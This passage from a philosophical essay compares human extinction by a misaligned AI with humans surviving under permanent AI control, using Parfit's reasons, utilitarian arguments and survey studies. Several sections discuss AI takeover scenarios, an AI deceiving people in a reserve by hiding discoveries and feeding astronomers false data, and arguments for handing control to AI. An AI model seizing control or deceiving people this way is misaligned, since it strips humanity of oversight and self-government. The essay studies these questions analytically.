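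How much custody would have to improve depends on the rule. If custody lasts as long as free survival and its centuries average *c*, the share is *c* ÷ 100 on the sum and (*c* − 40) ÷ 60 on the average. The average rule therefore ranks custody below extinction if *c* is less than 40, humanity's past average, and level with extinction if *c* is 40. On maximax, a steady 40 would get a share of 0, but a single century that reached 150 would raise it to 0.5, even if the other 999 scored 0.

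The single score of 10 also obscures differences between the ideal goods. Suppose that each century's score is the average of its scores for science, art and moral progress, and that custody leaves art at its free level of 100 but reduces the other two to 0. The overall score would be about 33, giving a share of 0.33 on the sum and −0.11 on the average. So on the average, custody could be slightly worse than extinction even if art flourished as it would under freedom, because science and moral progress would be missing. Maximax, applied to single achievements, could give a very different answer. If the greatest achievement of the free future would have been a work of art, the same custody might produce a work just as great and get a share of 1.

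### A reserve with hidden results

An AI that cared about human science might try to protect it by keeping people in a reserve and hiding everything the AI had discovered, so that they could make the discoveries themselves. Their physicists would work on real problems, and their Nobel Prizes would reward real effort and understanding.

If the first discovery by anyone uses up most of an achievement's value, hiding the results would not help, because the scientists would still be second without knowing it. On Bradford's account, hiding the results would help a great deal, because people cannot copy work they haven't seen. Science in the reserve, apart from the forbidden subjects, might then be worth nearly as much as science in a free world.

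The deception would do harm, however. The scientists would wrongly believe that they were the first to know what they had found. Sidgwick's man who preferred painful truths to comfortable fictions would surely object to this, even though his theorems were true and he had proved them himself. The deception might also make some of their science false. If the AI had built machines around other stars, it would have to hide them from the reserve's telescopes or feed the astronomers false data, and their best theories of the sky would then be wrong. Moral progress would suffer too, because people who do not know that they have a ruler cannot ask whether its rule is just.

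People would also die while they waited. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. At that rate, about 500 million would die if the AI had a cure and left human researchers to spend fifty years finding it. We would have to put an extraordinarily high value on finding the cure ourselves to think the wait worthwhile. The AI could release its cures and hide the rest of its knowledge, but it would have to explain where the cures came from, and it would take away one of the main reasons for doing biology.

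On Bradford's account, the AI would not need to lie. It could tell people that it had the answers and keep them in an archive for anyone who chose to consult it. Mathematicians could ignore the archive, as people ignore the solutions at the back of a puzzle book, while doctors used it whenever a patient needed something. A mathematician who looked up an answer would spoil only her own achievement, provided that she kept quiet about it. Hiding the archive would help only if people needed to believe they were first in order to make the effort. Go and chess players have kept working hard without that belief, though the young mathematicians of 2026 may find it harder to do so.

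## Whether the lives and achievements of AI systems count

Parfit's example is a war that kills everyone, leaving nobody to be happy or to prove theorems. He could therefore write of "mankind" without asking whether anything else might carry on in its place. But an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards. If AI systems can be happy, or can produce science and art that matter, some of what human extinction seems to destroy might continue without us.

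Parfit's later writing is compatible with counting the lives and achievements of AI systems. In *On What Matters, Volume Three*, Parfit (2017) hoped that "our descendants or successors" would spread through the galaxy, and that "future humans, or supra-humans" might achieve goods that we cannot now imagine. However, neither phrase suggests a successor that seizes power from us.

### What "humanity" means

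Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computers. These minds descend from scans of people in the distant past, and their psychology and virtual bodies are much like ours. Many of us would hesitate to call this extinction, which suggests that we care about more than a biological species. Mogensen thinks that what we should mean by "humanity" depends on why we want it to survive.

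Some people want to conserve humanity as something valuable that already exists, much as they might the Grand Canyon. They will naturally define humanity by likeness to present people, so the emulated minds would qualify but radically alien descendants would not. Other people care more about which values govern the future. They can accept very strange descendants if they become alien "for the right reasons", through changes in values that we could ratify.

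An AI that seized power would not count as humanity, whether humanity is defined by likeness or by values. If the AI kept people in custody, humanity would survive under the likeness definition, because those people would be ordinary humans. But custody would be hardly better than extinction under the values definition, because the AI's values would govern the Earth and whatever lies beyond it in both cases.

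This does not settle how good either outcome is. Mogensen holds that every being with moral status, human or not, contributes to the value of the future.

### If the AI systems are happy

Classical utilitarians value happiness equally, no matter whose it is. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) describes a prevailing approach that treats both human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as futures of roughly zero value. A classical utilitarian can agree about takeover only if the AI systems' own lives have a total value of about zero. In one online exchange, two people disagreed about how much to fear a takeover but gave similar estimates of the value of an AI-run future. One put it at 10 to 30 percent of the value of a human-run future, and the other at 15 percent.

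We can add the AI systems' happiness to the formula for the share of the loss avoided. Let *F* be the total happiness in free survival, *C* the human happiness in custody, and *A* the happiness of the AI systems, and suppose that *A* is the same whether they kill people or keep them in custody. Extinction is then worth *A* and custody *A* + *C*, so the share is *C* ÷ (*F* − *A*). If *F* is 100 and *C* is 1, the share is 0.01 when *A* is 0, 0.1 when *A* is 90, and 1 when *A* is 99. The share rises only because extinction is a smaller loss, since the human happiness in custody is the same in all three cases. If *A* is more than 100, extinction by AI is better than free survival, and the share is no longer useful.

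On these assumptions a utilitarian still prefers custody to extinction by *C*, however happy the AI systems are, because their happiness is the same in both outcomes. That changes if people use resources that the AI systems would have used. Suppose the same energy can support either one unit of human happiness or a thousand units of AI happiness. Each unit of human happiness then lowers the total by 999 units, so a utilitarian should think custody slightly worse than extinction. If humans had a billionth of the resources, the total would fall by about one part in a billion.

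### The charge that utilitarians would risk extinction

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that this way of thinking is dangerous because many people who build AI accept it. It claims that a large fraction of the people involved in AI development lean towards total utilitarianism. It also reports rough estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and 5 percent because they think AI will be fitter to survive. A forum thread, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, credits the essay to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

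In the essay's main scenario, people could risk human extinction without wanting it. The public votes to limit AI's power and keep humans in control of everything. Utilitarians at an AI company might think this vote would prevent an enormous amount of AI happiness. They might then release AI systems capable of taking over, and accept some risk that humanity would die out.

If human control meant 10¹⁶ lives on Earth, and AI control had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing 10⁵² happy minds, AI control would have an expected value of 10⁴³ lives. A utilitarian who maximizes expected happiness and believes those figures would have to choose AI control.

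One commenter in the forum thread replied that a misaligned AI would not try to make anyone happy, including itself, so people who want happy AI systems still have to solve alignment. Another answered that an AI whose goal was to maximize its own well-being might succeed very well while wiping us out. But somebody would first have to give it that goal reliably, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

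A utilitarian can also reply that free humanity could create happy AI systems later, after finding out which systems are conscious and what makes them happy. Releasing untested systems now makes sense only if they are more likely than free humanity to fill space with happiness. This reply depends on people eventually wanting to create happy AI systems, and some utilitarians doubt that they will.

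In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), guesses that a future that nobody steers by any particular set of values would have less than 1 percent of the value of the best one. AI Frontiers names him as an example of the thinking it warns against, but leaves out his conditions for a handover. He would hand over most important decisions only after the AI systems had done well with smaller ones and there was strong evidence that they were not scheming. He also suggests that humans could keep the resources near Earth. If the handover were permanent and covered human affairs too, it would still be custody, though people would have chosen it.

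An AI Frontiers essay objects to a similar compromise, which it attributes to Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Humans would keep 0.01 percent of resources, and the rest would go to AI systems capable of far more well-being than humans. The essay compares the human share to a terrarium, but on Bostrom's lower bound for biological humans in space, that share would support 10²⁸ lives, a trillion times as many as Earth would in a billion years. The essay's better objection is that utilitarians do not fully control how AI develops. If they could not secure both human survival and a vast amount of AI happiness, the essay predicts that they would choose the happiness.

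A reader in the forum thread objected that the AI Frontiers essay rejects impartiality only because it leads to a conclusion people dislike. Slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality required of them. This is a fair criticism of part of the essay, but the essay also argues that a small group should not gamble everyone's future on a theory most people reject, and that argument would hold even if the theory were true.

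It is less clear how much moral theory affects what people in the industry think about the risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. They found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes, rather than in their values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagree sharply about the danger, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. However, the interviews may understate differences in values, because anyone who would welcome extinction has good reason not to say so on a popular podcast.

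AI Frontiers recommends Eigenism, a theory on which we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected with them. A reader in the thread objected that Eigenism's founding paper seems to give the family dog about 75 percent of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. The post *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, but opposes replacing humans because of a preference for one's own kind. This preference may be a good reason for us to resist, but it does not show that the world would be worse without us, whereas Parfit's two reasons are both claims about which outcome is worse.

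### The work and the person who made it

People who value the ideal goods might care that a theorem has been proved and a great quartet written, whoever did it, or they might care that human beings did it. Parfit did not say which he had in mind.

Suppose that an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in 2100. If only the work matters, the proof is worth the same whether humans are extinct or living under AI control, so their survival adds nothing as far as that theorem goes. If only human achievement matters, the AI's proof is worth nothing in either case. Extinction then prevents all the discoveries people would have made, and survival under AI control saves only those they still make themselves.

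Neither view is easy to accept in its pure form. If the work alone mattered, a masterpiece that a random process typed out would be as valuable as one that somebody wrote. If only human achievements mattered, the finest music of an alien civilization would be worthless. A middle position is that an achievement needs an achiever, but not necessarily a human one. Bradford's account also requires effort, so an AI that found everything easy could produce magnificent proofs without achieving anything. It is also unclear whether a system that felt nothing would be making an effort, even if it searched for a proof for weeks.

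Sidgwick claimed that nothing has value except in relation to consciousness. If AI systems are not conscious, a quartet they wrote after our extinction would have no conscious listeners, whereas people who survived in custody could hear it. Someone who values great works only when they have a conscious audience would therefore have a strong reason to prefer custody, even if people never composed music again, and a few thousand attentive listeners might be enough of an audience.

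Moral progress is harder to separate from how it comes about. An AI society that had killed all humans might later treat all its own members justly, whereas one that kept humans alive but permanently powerless might be unjust for as long as it held them in custody. Judged by moral progress alone, custody could therefore be worse than human extinction.

We also need a way to combine the achievements of different species, a problem Mogensen says remains open. Suppose humans in custody would score 10 and AI systems 100. Adding the scores makes custody better than extinction, by 110 to 100. Averaging over the surviving species makes custody worse, by 55 to 100. If only the highest score matters, the two outcomes are equal.

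### Four cases

The table assumes that, wherever AI lives or achievements count, the AI systems do as well as free humanity would have done, whether people are extinct or in custody. It also assumes that any resources people use would otherwise have supported equally happy AI lives, and that where AI achievements count, they so far surpass ours that human work adds almost nothing. Finally, it assumes that people in custody have good lives and still achieve something.

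| Do AI lives count? | Do AI achievements count? | What makes extinction by AI specially bad | What separates it from custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Both reasons | Both: custody keeps some good lives and some human achievements |
| Yes | No | The reason from achievements | The reason from achievements, as far as people in custody still achieve things |
| No | Yes | The reason from lives | The reason from lives, as far as custody supports many good ones |
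| Yes | Yes | Neither reason | Neither reason |

If only AI lives count, a utilitarian could regard our extinction as a small loss, while someone who loves human science could think it a disaster. If only AI achievements count, the utilitarian could think it a disaster and the lover of science could regard it as a small loss. Only AI achievements might count if AI systems were brilliant but unconscious, as long as works can be valuable without a conscious audience. If works do need such an audience, unconscious systems could not preserve the value of those works after our extinction, and the loss of achievements would again be a reason against extinction.

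In the last case, extinction would still be horrific because it would kill billions of people, but neither of Parfit's reasons would make it much worse than that. Someone could still appeal to the philosopher Johann Frick's view, which Mogensen discusses, that humanity is valuable in itself because of its intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. On that view, AI happiness and AI theorems would not replace humanity, because humanity's value does not come from the happiness or knowledge it produces.

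### What AI systems might feel and make

Nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious, or whether the systems that might take over would be. AI Frontiers mentions emerging evidence that models behave as if they feel pleasure and pain, but accepts that there is no conclusive proof. Such behaviour is hard to interpret, because a system that learned from human writing might describe pain whether or not it felt any.

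Functionalists think that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. *A reflection on the posts I have written* argues that, on this view, it is hard to be confident that AI systems as complex as the human brain would lack a rich inner life. But this does not show that they would have one, let alone a pleasant one.

Mogensen notes that some philosophers think consciousness is enough for moral status without pleasure or pain, and others think preferences are enough without consciousness. His interview with Qureshi and Wiblin also covers the idea that beings without welfare might matter because they are autonomous. None of these views changes a classical utilitarian's total, which includes only happiness and suffering.

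The total value of AI systems' lives could also be negative. Mogensen reports the view that digital minds might make extremely good or extremely bad contributions to the future, partly because they would be easy to copy. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to be happy, miserable or unconscious, and the misery would be as great as the happiness. The expected value of their lives is then zero, so treating a takeover as a zero-value future would be right on average, but far too pessimistic if the systems were happy and far too optimistic if they were miserable. If they were miserable, extinction by AI would be worse than extinction by a virus, which would leave no such minds behind.

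It is just as uncertain whether a misaligned AI would produce anything a perfectionist would value. An AI whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would need excellent physics and engineering, so a good deal of science might survive our extinction. But it would stop doing research once further discoveries no longer helped it make paperclips, and it would have no use for string quartets or a just society. So even if it didn't matter who produced the works, our extinction could end art while science continued for a time, whereas people living under AI control might still make art.

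An AI that spared people might have different interests from one that killed them. If it kept us because its training had left it with some human preferences, it might also have acquired an interest in music or pure mathematics. Its own pursuits would then be a reason to prefer survival under AI control to extinction, in addition to the human lives and works saved. But an AI that kept people only to trade them to aliens might care no more about music than the paperclip maker does.

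## Which reason people give when asked about extinction

Parfit described two groups who would think extinction especially bad, but he had no data on how many people share either group's reason. Psychologists have since started to collect such data. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In each of three surveys, between 66 and 70 percent said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years. Fewer than one in ten said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

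In one of these surveys, conducted in July 2022, 185 Americans also rated reasons why extinction might be good or bad, on a scale from 1 (the very weakest) to 7 (the very strongest). They rated the loss of all human progress highest, followed by our failure to uphold a duty to protect future generations, and then the pain of the people who would die. The main article reports this order without the average ratings, so the gaps between the three reasons could be small or large.

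### Progress, duty and pain

The top reason seems to be the reason from achievements, but "progress" is broad enough to include vaccines and clean water, which matter mainly because they make people healthier and happier. Some participants may have had these in mind, and a utilitarian could give that kind of progress a 7. Sidgwick would have expected this, since he thought people value knowledge and art roughly in proportion to the happiness they bring.

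Participants might also have minded losing the progress already made or the progress still to come, but their ratings do not distinguish the two. Survival under AI control could preserve past progress but might end further progress.

The second reason mentions future generations, but it need not be utilitarian, because a duty to future people is different from the belief that it would be better if there were more of them. For example, our duty not to bury nuclear waste where it will poison people a thousand years from now concerns how we treat whoever is alive then. It does not require us to make sure that many people are alive, and if no one were, burying the waste carelessly would not have wronged anyone.

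In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2020) considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically. She argues that only the last two are valid under contractualism, roughly the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The first two are close to Parfit's two reasons, so a person could take duties to others very seriously and give no weight to either reason.

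Participants may have been thinking of a stronger duty, to ensure that future generations exist at all. Even this duty does not necessarily grow with the number of people, since a million descendants might satisfy it as well as ten billion.

If we let AI systems take permanent control of our descendants, we may have failed to protect them, however many there are. If everyone alive chose to have no children, we would have no descendants to fail. So on the weaker reading, the second most popular reason against extinction might count more heavily against custody than against this kind of extinction.

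The third reason concerns people alive at the time, so it belongs to neither of Parfit's groups. Participants probably gave it partly because of how they pictured extinction. Most people in Coleman and colleagues' survey assumed a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering. They thought painless extinction less bad, but on average still bad.

### Parfit's comparison as an experiment

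In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) based an experiment on Parfit's three outcomes. They asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more believable. People who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

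Each participant saw one of five versions, chosen at random. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Control: the catastrophe kills people | 23 | 19 |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44 | 35 |
| The catastrophe sterilizes people | 47 | 29 |
| Control, plus a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50 | 39 |
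| Survivors go on to a utopia | 77 | 67 |

In the control groups, about four in five people thought the first difference greater, as Parfit had predicted. One explanation is that they were thinking about the victims. The sterilization version tests this because it prevents future lives without killing anyone, much like Sidgwick's universal refusal to have children. It doubled the share of British participants who thought the second difference greater, but the American increase was smaller and not statistically significant. Most people in both countries still thought the first difference greater. They may still have been counting victims, since the first difference involves sterilizing four times as many people as the second.

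The utopia version had the largest effect. Schubert called it "a very strong manipulation" in a talk, *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism* (2018). The text said that if humanity survived, people would be much happier and live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way". These claims appeal to the reason from lives. But a future that is better in every way would presumably have better science and art too, and the text also said that war and crime would end, which most people would call moral progress. It added that after extinction "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever".

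The utopia text therefore strengthened both of Parfit's reasons. The rise from 23 to 77 percent could be due to the happier lives, the lost culture or both. The text also said that humanity would fully recover if 80 percent died, which the control group may have doubted. The experiment is good evidence that people care about what the future would be like, but it does not show which good features of that future they care about.

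The percentages exclude participants who ranked the three outcomes in an unexpected order, about one in six of the British control group. Their exclusion does not explain the utopia effect, because the share who found extinction uniquely bad still rises from 19 to 67 percent when all British participants are counted.

### How much people value extra happy lives

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* also reports a separate survey of 183 Americans about the utilitarian's premise that the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. On a scale from 1 (definitely not better) to 7 (definitely better), the average answer was 4.45, close to the midpoint of 4. People who gave higher answers were more likely to think extinction bad, but the correlation was only 0.22. On the usual interpretation, differences in the first belief account for about 5 percent of the differences in the second.

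People's views on extinction were more closely related to their expectations about the future, with a correlation of 0.51. The better they thought the future would be, the worse they thought extinction would be. But someone might expect a better future because people will be happier or because they will know more, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two reasons either. The weak correlation of 0.22 isn't decisive evidence against the reason from lives, since people can think extinction is bad simply because it would kill them and everyone they know. But it does suggest that most people who think extinction is bad are not reasoning like total utilitarians.

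Another study, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, asked people to compare two possible human histories with the same total happiness. In one, the population is a million for 300,000 years. In the other, it is a billion for 300 years. Each history contains 300 billion years of life, so a classical utilitarian should be indifferent if people are equally happy in both. Participants preferred the longer history.

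They might have thought that 300,000 years leaves more time for progress, although far fewer people would be working on it at once. Or they might want humanity to continue. As Fanciullo explains in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that humanity's own value, and not only the goodness of the lives in it, gives us reasons to continue the chain of generations. People who agree with him could think that a small, long-lasting reserve under AI custody is much better than extinction, even if it saved only a thousandth of the lives and produced no new science.

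### A question that joins extinction with disempowerment

The best-known surveys of AI researchers combine extinction and survival under AI control in the same questions. The research group AI Impacts has run these surveys since 2016. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the group asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version of the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, and a third covered only the next 100 years.

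The median answer to the first version was 5 percent. The Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) gives a median of 10 percent for the next round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The report rightly warns against treating this figure as the probability of extinction alone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question for an audience at Harvard, and Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put it to 241 language models. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably echo published polls.

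Because the question combines the two outcomes, the answers cannot show which one researchers think is worse. The word "similarly" also allows researchers with the same forecast to give different answers. Suppose two researchers both expect a 2 percent chance of extinction and an 18 percent chance of a comfortable custody. One cares about happy lives, considers this custody less severe than extinction, and answers 2 percent. The other cares about human achievement, considers custody almost as bad as extinction, and answers 20 percent.

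The version about control is even harder to interpret, because a permanent inability to control AI systems is a large part of custody. Answering it is therefore close to answering whether custody would cause itself.

### Four stories that would separate the reasons

None of these studies asks people to rank custody against extinction. An experiment could do so, and separate Parfit's two reasons, by varying future lives and future progress independently. Suppose that AI systems take permanent control without killing anyone. Each participant would read one of four stories about the next million years:

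- Ten billion people live at a time, and they go on making discoveries, creating great art and building fairer societies.
- Ten billion people live at a time, but they add nothing new.
- The population falls to a million because people choose to have fewer children. Progress continues as in the first story.
- The population falls to a million in the same way, and people add nothing new.

With a population of only a million, 99.99 percent of the future lives are lost. The population cannot be zero because somebody has to make the progress in the third story. The fourth story also has a million people. If it had none, it would differ from the third in whether humanity survives, which people seem to care about in itself. Readers of all four stories should be told that people are equally happy and that existing books, music and knowledge survive.

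Participants would then rate their story on a scale where 0 is as bad as extinction and 100 is as good as free survival, with negative ratings allowed. Divided by 100, a rating is that person's estimate of the share of the loss avoided. The results might look like this:

| | Progress continues | Progress stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people at a time | 80 | 30 |
| One million people at a time | 60 | 10 |

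In this invented case, continuing progress adds 50 points whatever the population, and the larger population adds 20 points whether or not progress continues. The most useful comparison is between ten billion happy people who discover nothing (30 points) and a million who continue to advance (60 points), because Parfit's two groups would disagree about it. Utilitarians would prefer the larger population, and people who care most about the ideal goods would prefer the one that continues to advance.

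The results might also show that the two reasons depend on each other. If the ratings were 80 and 15 in the top row and 15 and 10 in the bottom row, progress would add 65 points with a large population but only 5 with a small one. Participants would then value progress mainly when there were many people to share it.

Some participants may not believe that people could be happy without progress, even if the story describes them as happy. The researchers should ask participants how happy they imagined the people to be. Participants might also give custody low ratings simply because they dislike being ruled by machines, so the researchers should run the same four stories with humans in control.

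### What opinions can show about value

Even if nine in ten people preferred the million who continue to advance, that would not make human achievement more valuable than happy lives. Majorities have been wrong about moral questions, including slavery. But philosophers often appeal to what most people think, as Sidgwick did, and surveys can check whether most people do think it.

Surveys can also show when an answer is poorly thought out. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, the reminder was only that humanity could have a long future if it survived and none if it went extinct. Participants could have worked this out for themselves, yet it raised the British share from 23 to 50 percent. Many people in the control group had probably not considered the long term, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would value on reflection. However, the reminder may also have hinted at the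 answer the researchers wanted.

People who have thought about extinction for longer give different answers. Of 28 people whose most important cause was reducing existential risk, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without a reminder or a promise of utopia. We can't tell whether reflection led them to this view or people who already held it were drawn to the cause.

The reasons people endorse may also have little effect on their priorities. The typical American in the 2022 survey by Coleman and colleagues put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought it would have to reach 30 percent before preventing extinction should be society's very highest priority. Neglect of future lives cannot fully explain such a high threshold, because even without counting future lives or discoveries, a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

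## Ranking custody against extinction on both reasons, or on neither

Many people care about both future happiness and future achievements, so they need a way to combine two assessments of custody that may differ widely. Suppose that under custody as many people live as under free survival, and just as happily, but they add nothing to science, art or moral progress. The share of extinction's loss that custody avoids is then 1 if we count lives and 0 if we count achievements, whether we add the achievements up or look only at the highest.

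### Three ways to combine the reasons

The simplest method gives each reason a fixed weight. If lives make up a fraction *w* of everything extinction would destroy, and achievements make up the rest, the combined share is

(*w* × share for lives) + ((1 − *w*) × share for achievements)

This custody keeps a share *w* of what extinction would destroy, where *w* is the weight given to lives. Someone who gives lives a weight of 0.9 thinks it keeps nine-tenths, and someone who gives them 0.1 thinks it keeps a tenth. Both prefer custody to extinction. But if they maximize expected value, the first should risk extinction to avoid custody only when the chance of free survival is above 90 percent, while the second should do so whenever it is above 10 percent.

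The weights are hard to keep fixed, though. Suppose that in a free future on Earth, the lives are worth as much as the achievements, so *w* is 0.5. If humanity settled space, there would be 10¹⁶ times as many lives, by Bostrom's lower bound. Unless the value of achievements grew as much, lives would account for nearly all the value, and *w* would be close to 1. To keep the weights equal, we would have to value each life less as the number of lives grew.

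Parfit's second group might instead give achievements strict priority and consider happiness only when achievements tie. Our custody ties with extinction on achievements, so the group would rank custody higher because it contains more happiness.

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar case. She imagines a virus that removes people's ability to reason but leaves them alive, and argues that Parfit's second group should not prefer this to extinction, since what matters to them disappears either way. That follows if they give happiness no value, but Parfit wrote that they give it a little, so billions of contented people are still a reason for them to prefer survival.

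Under strict priority, the slightest loss of achievement would reverse this preference, since no amount of happiness could make up for it. Strict priority would also require us to give up a happy custody for a one-in-a-billion chance of free survival, even though everyone would almost certainly die. A milder version might limit the value of all future happiness to a hundredth of the value of all future achievements. The gamble would then be worth taking only if the chance of free survival were at least about 1 percent.

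Other people think only one of the two reasons is right but are unsure which. Suppose someone is 60 percent confident in the reason from lives and 40 percent confident in the reason from achievements. If she treats the gap between extinction and free survival as equally large on both views, her share is 0.6, the same as if she had given lives a weight of 0.6. But a utilitarian who expects 10¹⁶ future lives may think far more is at stake. If the gap is a thousand times larger on the utilitarian view, her share is over 0.999, and even 1 percent confidence in the reason from lives would give her about 0.91. Neither view includes a rule for converting its units into the other's. She could avoid the conversion by acting on whichever view she finds more likely, but then her share would jump from 0 to 1 as her confidence in the reason from lives passed 50 percent.

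Mogensen adds that asymmetries among moral theories may push this kind of reasoning towards pessimism. For example, several theories give misery more weight than happiness, and hardly any give it less. Someone who takes all of them a little seriously will therefore think worse of any future that contains misery, whether or not AI is in charge.

### When the reasons point in opposite directions

In the example so far, the weights affect how good custody is but never make it worse than extinction. They can make it worse than extinction if one of the two shares is negative.

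The same happy, idle custody has a negative share on achievements if we average them. In the earlier example, past centuries scored 40 on average and free survival would add centuries that score 100. If custody lasts as long as free survival would and all its centuries score 0, its share is about −0.67. Miserable lives can produce the opposite conflict, where achievements favor custody and lives favor extinction. Suppose that people in custody produce half the achievements of free people, but their lives are slightly worse than nothing, which gives custody a share of −0.1 on lives.

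| Form of custody | Lives weigh 0.9 | Lives weigh 0.5 | Lives weigh 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy and idle, achievements summed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Happy and idle, achievements averaged | 0.83 | 0.17 | −0.5 |
| Slightly miserable, half the achievements | −0.04 | 0.2 | 0.44 |

Custody is worse than extinction in the second row if lives weigh less than 0.4, and in the third row if they weigh more than about 0.83. Someone who gave achievements strict priority would choose extinction over the happy world in the second row, but would choose the miserable world in the third row over extinction. I doubt many people would accept both choices.

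People living in the happy, idle world would also have reasons of their own to carry on. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the most important reasons for prolonging our species are partial, meaning they come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will probably favour extinction in the end, and that our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. If averaging is the right rule, people in idle custody would already face this conflict, because they would have children and friends to live for even though every further century made human history worse.

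### People alive now

We can prefer custody to extinction without caring about future lives or future achievements. If the eight billion people alive today would otherwise live another forty years on average, an AI that killed everyone would take 320 billion years of life from them. Custody would let the survivors keep those years, which is a strong reason to prefer it as long as their lives stay worth living.

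On this view a last generation without children might have a share close to 1, although its share is less than a millionth on the reason from lives. If half of humanity died in the takeover, as Greenblatt expects on average, the share would be about one half. The share would be negative if AI systems treated people so badly that those people would have been better off dead.

However, this concern favours custody only over an extinction that kills people. If everyone freely chose not to have children, nobody would die early or lose their freedom, so someone who cared only about people alive now might prefer that extinction to custody.

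### Humanity as something to conserve

People who want to conserve humanity as something valuable that already exists will ask whether custody would preserve it. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He thought we can value a thing as the particular thing it is or because of its special relation to us. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes this bias as not absolute, so a large enough gain could presumably justify a replacement.

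Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that sustaining humanity is the appropriate response to its final value, the value it has for its own sake. We can cherish and protect something without wanting more of it, so on this view humanity's survival matters much more than the size of its population. A reserve of a million people might conserve humanity almost as well as a full planet, but the AI would have to allow births. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones.

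The capacities that Frick values include complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the ability to make and appreciate art. He may not want to conserve people who could no longer use them. People who could do science but are not allowed to might still have the capacity for it, just as a Stradivarius in a glass case is still a Stradivarius. However, people have to learn and practise their skills. If nobody did mathematics for a thousand years, the people alive then might have the potential to become mathematicians, but none of them would be one.

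Frick wants humanity to flourish, not merely survive as it "grimly soldiers on". He also imagines generations that each start from scratch, unaware that anyone came before them. He thinks the species would survive in that case, but much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. An AI that hid human history from people in a reserve would come close to creating this situation.

Finneron-Burns asks whether, on Frick's view, humanity would end when flourishing ended or would go on but lose its value. She argues that either way he should not object to extinction if everyone's life would be wretched. In comfortable custody, though, people could still argue, fall in love, raise children and play Mozart. They would be using most of the capacities on Frick's list, so he should prefer their survival to extinction. He would have less reason to prefer it as the AI's restrictions spread from a few sciences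 to the rest of life.

Mogensen doubts that conservatism supports human survival as strongly as its defenders think. Cohen wanted to conserve only what is valuable on the whole, and humanity is capable of profound evil. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. Mogensen thinks that a future with enough suffering for total utilitarians to recommend extinction would be strong evidence that humanity lacks the value conservatives want to preserve. Conservatism therefore offers little support for human survival under AI control if people's lives would be miserable.

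He also points out that people who want to conserve species and ecosystems have good reason to regard humanity as a threat. Over the last 500 years, the extinction rates of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been at least as high as those of the five great mass extinctions. An AI that let humans live but stopped them destroying habitats might even suit these people better than human survival without AI control.

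### A shared project

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a critical review of *Reasons and Persons*, Adams (1989) questioned whether we can rank whole futures with entirely different people in them as better or worse. He preferred to start from a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. This project includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the search for scientific and philosophical understanding, the development of particular cultural traditions, and our interest in our children's and grandchildren's lives. He thought we owe the project some loyalty and have reason to pursue policies that advance it.

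Much of this resembles Parfit's list of ideal goods, but Adams did not put the highest achievements first. He thought the shape of human history and its connection with the past mattered in addition to how well people live at any one time. People in custody who kept their languages and religions, and taught their children old songs and proofs, would carry on part of the project even if they never surpassed earlier generations. They could not achieve a just society if such a society must govern itself, and they would lose any research the AI forbade. Adams also believed that beings from another planet would owe the project respect if they had some understanding of it. If he was right, an AI that understood us would owe the project the same respect, whether or not the AI cared about it.

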